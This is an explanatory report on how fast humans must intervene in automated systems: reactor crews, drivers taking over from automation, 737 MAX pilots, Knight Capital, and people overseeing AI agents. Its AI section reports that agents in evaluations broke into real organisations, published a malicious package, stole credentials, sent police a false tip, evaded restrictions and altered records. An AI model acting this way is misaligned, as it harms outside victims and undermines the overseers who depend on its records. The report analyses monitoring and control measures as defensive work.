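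If a reactor is designed so that accidents develop more slowly, the company may also employ fewer operators. In its 2016 guidance, the NRC expected developers of small modular reactors to ask for exemptions from the minimum staffing rules, and included a method for testing whether a smaller crew could handle the busiest situations. A smaller crew may use up some of the extra time because one person has to do several jobs in sequence, as field operators do during a fire.

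The rules on digital protection have also become more flexible. In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners approved a policy, included in the 2024 guidance, that allows applicants to use risk estimates to decide how to address a common-cause failure. An applicant that shows the failure does not contribute significantly to risk may not need a separate automatic or manual backup. The policy applies to all types of nuclear power plant.

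The NRC is also paying more attention to systems that fail only partly, as its staff urged in 2008. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) provides guidance for reviewing how such faults affect operators. A crew that relies on digital displays for both alarms and procedures could lose time to these faults at every stage of the response, even if the plant's physical deadline is unchanged.

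If the NRC adopts the licensing changes it proposed in July 2026, a plant might be able to replace an automatic action with a manual one without prior approval, depending on the final rule. The agency might then check the time estimates behind the human error probability only after the change, as happened at Salem.

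## Drivers and pilots who must take over from automation

A reactor crew that backs up an automatic system usually has minutes to act. Drivers and pilots may have only seconds, and a driver may be reading when the car issues a takeover request. Research on these takeovers uses different terms from nuclear HRA, but most have a counterpart there. The "time budget" is the time available. "Takeover time" usually runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or pedals, so it covers cognition but only the start of execution.

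SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of automation that differ in how ready the driver should be to take over. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. With a Level 3 system, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request.

### The ten-second rule for automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without the driver's help. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency describes them as among the first commercial systems that a driver can safely hand control to. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021. It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h. The March 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h,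 on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

When the system can't continue, it has to ask the driver to take over and keep driving in the meantime:

- At the start, the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or vibration. It also shuts off any entertainment on its built-in screens.
- Within 4 seconds, the warning becomes stronger and has to include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
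- After at least 10 seconds without a response, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop.

For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for an unassisted car to stop first. The regulation aims to keep braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared (m/s²). If the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate, it needs these distances:

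| Speed | Distance in the first 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 seconds |

For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, the car issues a takeover request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately, without waiting for the driver to take over.

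The system itself has to brake for a blocked lane or a slowing car, so the driver does not have to take over within the ten seconds to avoid a crash. The driver can still take over while the car is stopping. In HRA terms, a driver who misses the ten seconds has failed to take over in time, but the consequence should be a stopped car rather than a collision.

The car must also check that the driver is available before it requests a takeover. It counts the driver as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have confirmed this in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. If a driver lost consciousness at 130 km/h, these limits would allow the car to drive on for 55 seconds (30 before the warning, 15 during it and 10 after the takeover request) and then brake for about 9 seconds.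 The car would travel about 2.1 km before it stopped, or further if the manufacturer chose to wait longer than 10 seconds after the request before braking.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest meta-analysis, covering 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times from different experimental conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

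Against a ten-second time budget, 2.72 seconds gives a margin of (10 − 2.72) / 2.72, or 268%. That would easily meet the 2004 fire panel's factor of 2, but 2.72 seconds is an average and leaves out drivers who never responded. All but five of the studies used simulators, where a slow response has no real consequences.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
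|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual request only | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Long time budget, compared with a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |

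The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The difference between holding a phone and watching a fixed screen makes sense physically, because a driver has to put the phone down before steering. The effect of practice means the experimental results may not carry over to real driving, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part in more than one condition, while a driver on the road may go months without a takeover request.

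The last row is awkward for HRA analysts because they normally estimate the time required separately from the time available, yet drivers with more time use more of it, perhaps to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it is a poor measure of how quickly those drivers could have acted. A fast response in an emergency may also be a poor one. Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes.

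The two meta-analyses found opposite effects of traffic on takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic lengthened takeovers by about half a second, while Sekadakis and Yannis found shorter times in heavier traffic and suggested that drivers were more alert. An analyst therefore can't safely adjust an average takeover time from one road for the traffic on another.

Real cars have also produced different times from simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, including one with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. They calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds from these reports, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. By contrast, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-urgent takeovers.

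### How many drivers would be late

An analyst can use an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), included in a review by Liang and colleagues, to estimate how many drivers would miss a time budget. Drivers were reading when the car signaled them to take over. Older drivers took 4.33 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.84 seconds), and younger drivers took 3.61 seconds (standard deviation 1.79 seconds).

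Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so the lognormal calculation used for control-room crews is a reasonable choice here. For the older drivers, the spread and median are

σ = √ln[1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²] ≈ 0.41

T½ = 4.33 / √[1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²] ≈ 3.99 seconds

and the share who would take longer than seven seconds is

1 − Φ[ln(7 / 3.99) / 0.41] ≈ 0.08

The same calculation gives these shares for other time budgets:

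| Time budget | Older drivers who would be late | Younger drivers who would be late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 29% | 18% |
| 7 seconds | 8% | 5% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Experiments with distracted drivers often use a time budget of seven seconds. That is over 60% longer than the older drivers' average takeover time, but about one in 12 of these older drivers would still be late. A ten-second budget would prevent most of the late takeovers.

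As with control-room crews, the choice of distribution matters most for the longest time budget. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation would put only 0.1% of the older drivers beyond ten seconds. The experiment was not urgent, so some drivers could probably have been faster, but the calculation leaves out anyone who is asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to predict crashes or to set a safe time budget.

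Liang and colleagues propose that cars adapt the time budget to the driver by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets exceeded the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds by an average of 6.00 seconds, or 226%, although the studies used different criteria for recommending a budget. A budget can also be too long, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm.

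### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

Most takeover experiments measure time only up to the driver's first input. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), for example, simulator participants had eight seconds to regain control, which they could do by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. A button press shows that the driver has responded, but not that they have understood the traffic or made the car safe.

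UN Regulation 157 partly addresses this problem. After a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that the driver is looking mainly at the road or mirrors. Deliberate steering, braking or accelerating can also end automated control, subject to other conditions. The gaze check is useful for testing whether the driver has begun to look for what is wrong, but it can't show whether the driver has found it.

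In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. They manually selected 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or continued following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still getting closer to the one ahead when the automation switched off.

Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. The median time to resolve a conflict was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of the conflicts lasted more than five seconds.

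A falling time to collision doesn't necessarily mean that the driver is braking too gently. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, then

change in time to collision per second = −1 + (s × b) / c²

If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. That time starts to rise only when the car brakes harder than 10² / 40 = 2.5 m/s², yet steady braking at 1.25 m/s² would be just enough to avoid a collision. The 78.5% therefore shows that danger often continues to grow after a takeover, but it doesn't show that most drivers handled the takeover badly.

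In the timeline, the time required should therefore run until the driver has brought the situation under control. The calculation for older drivers implies that 5% need more than 7.8 seconds to make their first input. Adding the median of 2.1 seconds from the road recordings gives 9.9 seconds, which reduces the margin in a ten-second budget from 268% to about 1%. This sum is rough because it combines two different groups. The road drivers used Level 2 systems, which require them to keep watching, and often intervened without a request. A driver who had been reading might need longer than 2.1 seconds.

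### The assumed pilot response in the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers also rely on people to take over quickly. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report written after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, examines what Boeing had assumed about pilots. It concerns the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software Boeing added because the aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions.

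MCAS operated during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, the software lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor.

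Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unintended movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorized procedure if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. The NTSB report gives no figure in seconds. In HRA terms, the time required for an immediate response is almost zero, so nearly any time available would pass the feasibility test.

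Boeing tested pilots' responses to the failure in an engineering simulator. The simulator moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the force on the control column and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the pilots didn't get the other warnings that sensor would set off. Boeing rated the failure "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and the FAA accepted the rating.

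In the accidents, the faulty sensor caused a stall warning that shook the captain's control column from around takeoff, before MCAS activated. Other alerts showed that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude. Crews on three flights faced this combination:

| Flight | Response to MCAS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | The crew countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
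| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | The crew countered more than 20 movements, but not the last few completely | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | The crew countered two movements, at least partly, and used the cutout switches, but electric trim was later restored | 157 people died |

The Ethiopian captain started to correct the first movement about three seconds after it ended, or 12 seconds after it began. The time required extended beyond this first input, as it does after a driver puts a hand on the wheel, because the crew still had to identify the right procedure and disconnect the motor with the aircraft trimmed well enough to fly by hand. When they disconnected it, the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column. Flight data indicated that the motor was connected again shortly before the crash, and MCAS made another nose-down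 movement.

The safe landing shows that the response was feasible in the NRC's sense, but not that it was reliable. The sensor error was about 59 degrees on the Ethiopian aircraft and 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights, so the flights were not identical trials. Even so, each crew responded differently from the others and from what Boeing had assumed.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Each alert can point to a different checklist, and competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and delay the most important response. Boeing's test, like the reactor simulators at Salem and Robinson, left out part of what crews would face.

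After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the signs of an MCAS failure and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position. This gave crews better instructions, but the second crash happened four months later. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, which included assessing pilots' responses to all the alerts a failure could cause, on the 737 MAX and other airliners, and developing validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA-industry study had already called for better methods in 2002.

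The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020 after requiring new software. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and pilots can overcome it by pulling on the column. Because an aircraft can't stop mid-flight while its crew works out what is wrong, this design limits the harm the failure can do and gives the crew more time.

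### Stopping without the driver

Some takeover requests come too late for drivers to act on. In real-vehicle tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), one car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. The shortest of the 520 mean takeover times in the 2019 meta-analysis was 0.69 seconds. An analyst would have to rule out a takeover that relied on these requests, although a driver already watching the road might react sooner.

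To solve this problem, the car needs to issue its takeover request earlier, not more loudly, or handle the situation itself with a minimum risk manoeuvre. In this manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and heads for the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. If that isn't possible, the car stops in its own lane. It then stays where it is until someone drives it away, and the driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the car.

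Stopping in a motorway lane still exposes the occupants to traffic from behind. A severe failure may also damage the equipment the car needs to stop safely, and the regulation accepts that such a car may no longer meet all its requirements.

A car also can't respond to a danger it hasn't detected. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which a car was rapidly approaching another. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. The recordings don't show whether the sensors, the software or the recording system caused the mismatch. These were Level 2 cars with a driver watching. If a driverless car failed to detect a vehicle, that vehicle would not trigger a stop or a request for help.

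A manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can cause harm if the car's software misclassifies what has happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and correctly stopped, but its software misclassified the collision and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Remote staff at driverless taxi companies generally don't fill the role of a driver who takes over within seconds. At Waymo, for example, they answer queries that the car sends about a confusing situation while it keeps driving itself. The car therefore has to avoid collisions without their help, and their response time mainly affects how long the car blocks the road.

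That delay can become a problem when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered many dark traffic signals. The company said its cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of requests led to delays and added to congestion.

If 100 cars request help at the same time and ten people are on duty, the last cars wait five minutes for an answer, even though each request takes 30 seconds to handle.

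## People who must stop trading systems and AI agents

Trading software and AI agents often carry on until somebody stops them, and they can act thousands of times while a person is still working out what an alert means. A driverless car, by contrast, can usually stop and wait if nobody answers it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a fault in the software that sent its orders to the exchanges cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

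A technician had installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers and missed the last one, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but a change in 2005 disabled that check, and Knight did not retest the code. After trading opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server responded to 212 small customer orders by sending order after order to the market. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

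At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began sending staff e-mails that named the old code in an error message, and it had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Anyone who understood the first one would have had 89 minutes to fix the server before the open. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so an HRA analyst could not have counted them as a cue.

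As soon as the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but they had trouble finding the cause. The account collected trades from several sources, and the monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raise an alarm or keep up with heavy trading. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. One attempt made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old code too.

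Knight's staff did not need to diagnose the problem before disconnecting the system. A rule could have required them to disconnect it once a position passed a set size, just as a fire alone is reason to pull the relief-valve fuses. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

Even with a good rule, people would have been too slow to prevent a large loss. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning, so its positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, the trades would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so Knight might still have lost roughly $100 million if a crew had disconnected the system after ten minutes, though the final loss also depended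 on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have systems that automatically blocked orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit or that looked mistaken or duplicated. Knight could automatically shut down some strategies in one trading group, but it had no such control for the whole firm. It also did not adequately compare the orders leaving the faulty system with those coming in. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

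### How long AI agents went unnoticed

At Knight, staff spent most of the time after the market opened diagnosing the problem. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by browsing websites or running commands on a computer. In several incidents with AI agents that came to light in 2026, most of the time passed before anyone knew there was a problem.

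On July 18, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site for unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it were a person who might know something.

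*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. By the dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another 9 to tell the police. Even if it had called within a minute of finding the tip, the police would have heard 72 days late. The website's spam filter kept the tip from reaching investigators.

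The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it has turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it is confident its monitoring can catch such behavior.

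Earlier in the year, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise asked the model to break into a mock network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) give enough dates to compare these intrusions with the police tip:

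| Action | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Earliest of three incidents found in July | April | July 24 | About three to four months |
| A fourth incident | January | August | Six to eight months |

Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It began reviewing its records on July 23, after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The July search missed the January intrusion, which was found only when Anthropic was collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator.

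One of the intrusions had a much shorter deadline. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry where programmers download code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's automated security removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. To prevent this, a person would have had to notice the upload and get the package removed well within the hour, since finding it in a review weeks later could only help the victims clean up.

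The cue was available early in the exercise, when the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. Further reasoning then led it to conclude that it was in a simulation. As with Knight's 97 e-mails, nobody was reading the record that contained the warning. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

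In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, an OpenAI agent spent five days breaking into outside computers to reach the AI software company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models. A person alerted on the first day would have ample time to respond.

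These cases do not show how long it usually takes to notice an agent's mistake. A company that goes back through old records will mostly find what its monitoring missed, and an action that a monitor blocked at once is less likely to make the news. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the intrusions in the cybersecurity exercises, which ran without them. But in all the cases in the table, reacting faster after detection would have made almost no difference.

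### A hypothetical intervention

Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its customer database, and the agent deletes the wrong records (the figures here are invented). The database keeps deleted records for 30 minutes before erasing them permanently. The monitoring software checks the agent's activity in batches, so the alert reaches a reviewer 20 minutes after the deletion. The reviewer takes 12 minutes to read the logs and decide something is wrong, then 3 more to revoke the agent's access, which also halts the erasure.

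Time available = 30 − 20 = 10 minutes

Time required = 12 + 3 = 15 minutes

Time margin = (10 − 15) / 15 = −33%

The intervention is infeasible, and the company needs to find more than five minutes. Here is what it would gain by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Time available | Time required | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access in 1 minute instead of 3 | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | −23% |
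| Review the alert in 6 minutes instead of 12 | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 11% |
| Send the alert after 5 minutes instead of 20 | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | 67% |
| Keep deleted records for 60 minutes instead of 30 | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | 167% |

A faster way to revoke access cannot solve the problem. Revoking access takes only three minutes, so the reviewer would still be two minutes late even with an instant stop button.

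Halving the review time makes the intervention barely feasible. If the figures are median times and the time required has a spread of 0.5, similar to that of some control-room crews, the reviewer would still be late about 42% of the time. The earlier alert would reduce this to 15%, and the longer recovery period to about 2.5%. Only the longer recovery period would meet the 2004 fire panel's factor of 2. The order of these results means more than the percentages, because nobody has established that the spread for reactor crews applies to people who review AI agents.

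### What each remedy costs

**Approval before irreversible steps** removes the deadline, because the step doesn't happen until a person agrees. It would have suited both the police tip and the malicious package, where a single action was enough to do harm. But somebody has to decide in advance which steps need approval, and reviewing requests takes people's time. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each request can handle five an hour. If six arrive every hour, eight will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and a new one will wait 96 minutes.

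A queue of approval requests delays the agent's work but does not let harm through, provided that the agent waits for approval. A queue of alerts is more dangerous, because the agent has already acted and the wait uses up the time available to respond. The greater risk with approvals is that people stop reading the requests carefully. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 40 a day will see a harmful one about every 25 working days, after approving nearly a thousand that were fine.

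Research gives mixed support for putting a person in the loop. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how companies can deploy agents reliably, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It also identifies overreliance on the AI as a central way human review fails. However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes several systems in which an agent did better with human help than alone. These findings are compatible because human help can improve a weak agent's results even if the two together still do worse than an expert working alone. Neither result shows how well a tired reviewer would spot one harmful request in a thousand.

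**Rate limits** restrict how much an agent can do before someone notices. Suppose the agent in the example permanently deletes 1,000 records a minute. When the reviewer stops it after 35 minutes, it has deleted 35,000. With a limit of 10 a minute, it would have deleted 350. But a legitimate job of 60,000 deletions would then take 100 hours instead of one. Companies can reduce this delay by allowing higher limits for jobs that someone has checked in advance. Almost any rate limit would still allow a single harmful action, such as sending a false tip to the police.

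With **automatic suspension**, no person has to act urgently. If the company's software suspended the agent as soon as it raised the alert, the agent would stop ten minutes before the erasure, and the reviewer could take as long as necessary. Anthropic has since built a classifier that acts even earlier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It checks for a model that is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

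The harm done by suspending agents depends mainly on how many alarms are false. When Anthropic widened its search for intrusions to 481 million records, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those records more closely and found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. The first scan was deliberately broad, which is sensible in a search but would be unworkable as a trigger for suspending agents, because it would interrupt millions of harmless tasks. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may also leave the database in a worse state than before.

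Making actions reversible gives the largest gain in the example, and it often costs little. A company can hold outgoing e-mails for ten minutes or keep deleted files for a month. With a day to recover the records, the reviewer would have 1,420 minutes for a 15-minute job. But storage costs money, and some data must be erased promptly for legal reasons. Many actions also cannot be reversed. PyPI removed the malicious package, but that did not recover the credentials Claude had already stolen.

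Faster alerts require more computing power, and they help only if somebody is on duty to receive them. People cannot read all the records themselves. At one minute each, the 9.2 million flagged records would have taken one person about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work. Software therefore has to select which records people see, and reviewers depend on that selection as well as their own judgment.

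A company would combine these remedies according to how the harm accumulates. Knight's losses grew with every trade, so an automatic limit on its positions would have prevented most of them. If a single action can do harm, the check has to come before that action.

### What the EU's Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that tidies a database would not normally be classed as high-risk.

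Developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- guard against relying on it too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

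Article 14 does not set a response time or a time margin. In the database example, the company could provide a stop button and the reviewer would still be too late to use it. The duty to help people detect abnormal behavior is more useful here because it concerns the 20 minutes before the alert. A regulator could also argue that oversight is not "effective" if the reviewer can never act in time, but the article does not require anyone to calculate the time margin. The US market access rule is stricter on this point because it requires brokers to block certain orders automatically instead of relying on someone to stop them.

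*READY or Not* warns that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. A company could appoint a reviewer, train them and give them a stop button without measuring how long they take.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them in July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

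### How far reactor methods carry over

Little published work applies HRA to people overseeing AI agents. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) brings together HRA, AI and models of human performance, a much broader subject than whether someone can stop an agent in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for effective oversight and draws on research into how people rely on AI advice.

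*READY or Not* comes closest to the reasoning in a PRA. It tests the person and the agent together, and treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. That rate corresponds to one minus the human error probability (HEP) and applies only to the kinds of tasks, reviewers and software in the test.

The reactor method starts from a known cue, such as a pressure reading. With an AI agent, analysts may not know what the first sign of trouble will look like. Anthropic's first search missed the January intrusion even though the company knew what kind of incident it was looking for. An agent may also affect the evidence. In simulated tests, Anthropic has seen agents alter records and mislabel transcripts. Reviewers therefore need some records that the agent cannot change, just as operators who back up failed protection software need displays that do not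 depend on that software.

The time window is also harder to calculate for an agent than for a reactor. A reactor's window follows from its physics, but an agent can switch a second later to an action with a different deadline. Analysts can still calculate the window for particular actions, such as a bank transfer that the sender can cancel for an hour or a file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days. The calculation is much less convincing for an agent with open access to the internet, because the list of its possible actions has no obvious end.

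Companies can do more about the lack of rehearsed procedures. They could have a test agent make a harmless but forbidden change, without warning the reviewers, and time how long the reviewers take to stop the agent. The timing would have to start when the agent acts. If a manager began the exercise by telling the reviewers that an agent had gone wrong, it would leave out the time needed to notice the problem, as a job performance measure does. Noticing the problem took 72 of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case.

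These measurements would go out of date quickly, because a company may replace the model behind its agent several times a year, whereas a reactor's pumps and valves may stay the same for decades. Models can also differ in whether they stop themselves. In July, Anthropic found intrusions involving three models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, and Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, but only after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one company's application. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. An analyst could not use this evidence to justify relying on an agent to stop itself.

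Several failures can also have the same cause. In all four intrusions, the same partner had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. In one case, four separate runs attacked the same organization. A company that runs hundreds of copies of an agent could receive hundreds of alerts at once, so it needs to time its reviewers with a full queue as well as with a single alert. If the software that screens those alerts uses the same model as the agents, it may make the same mistakes, like two protection channels running the same software.
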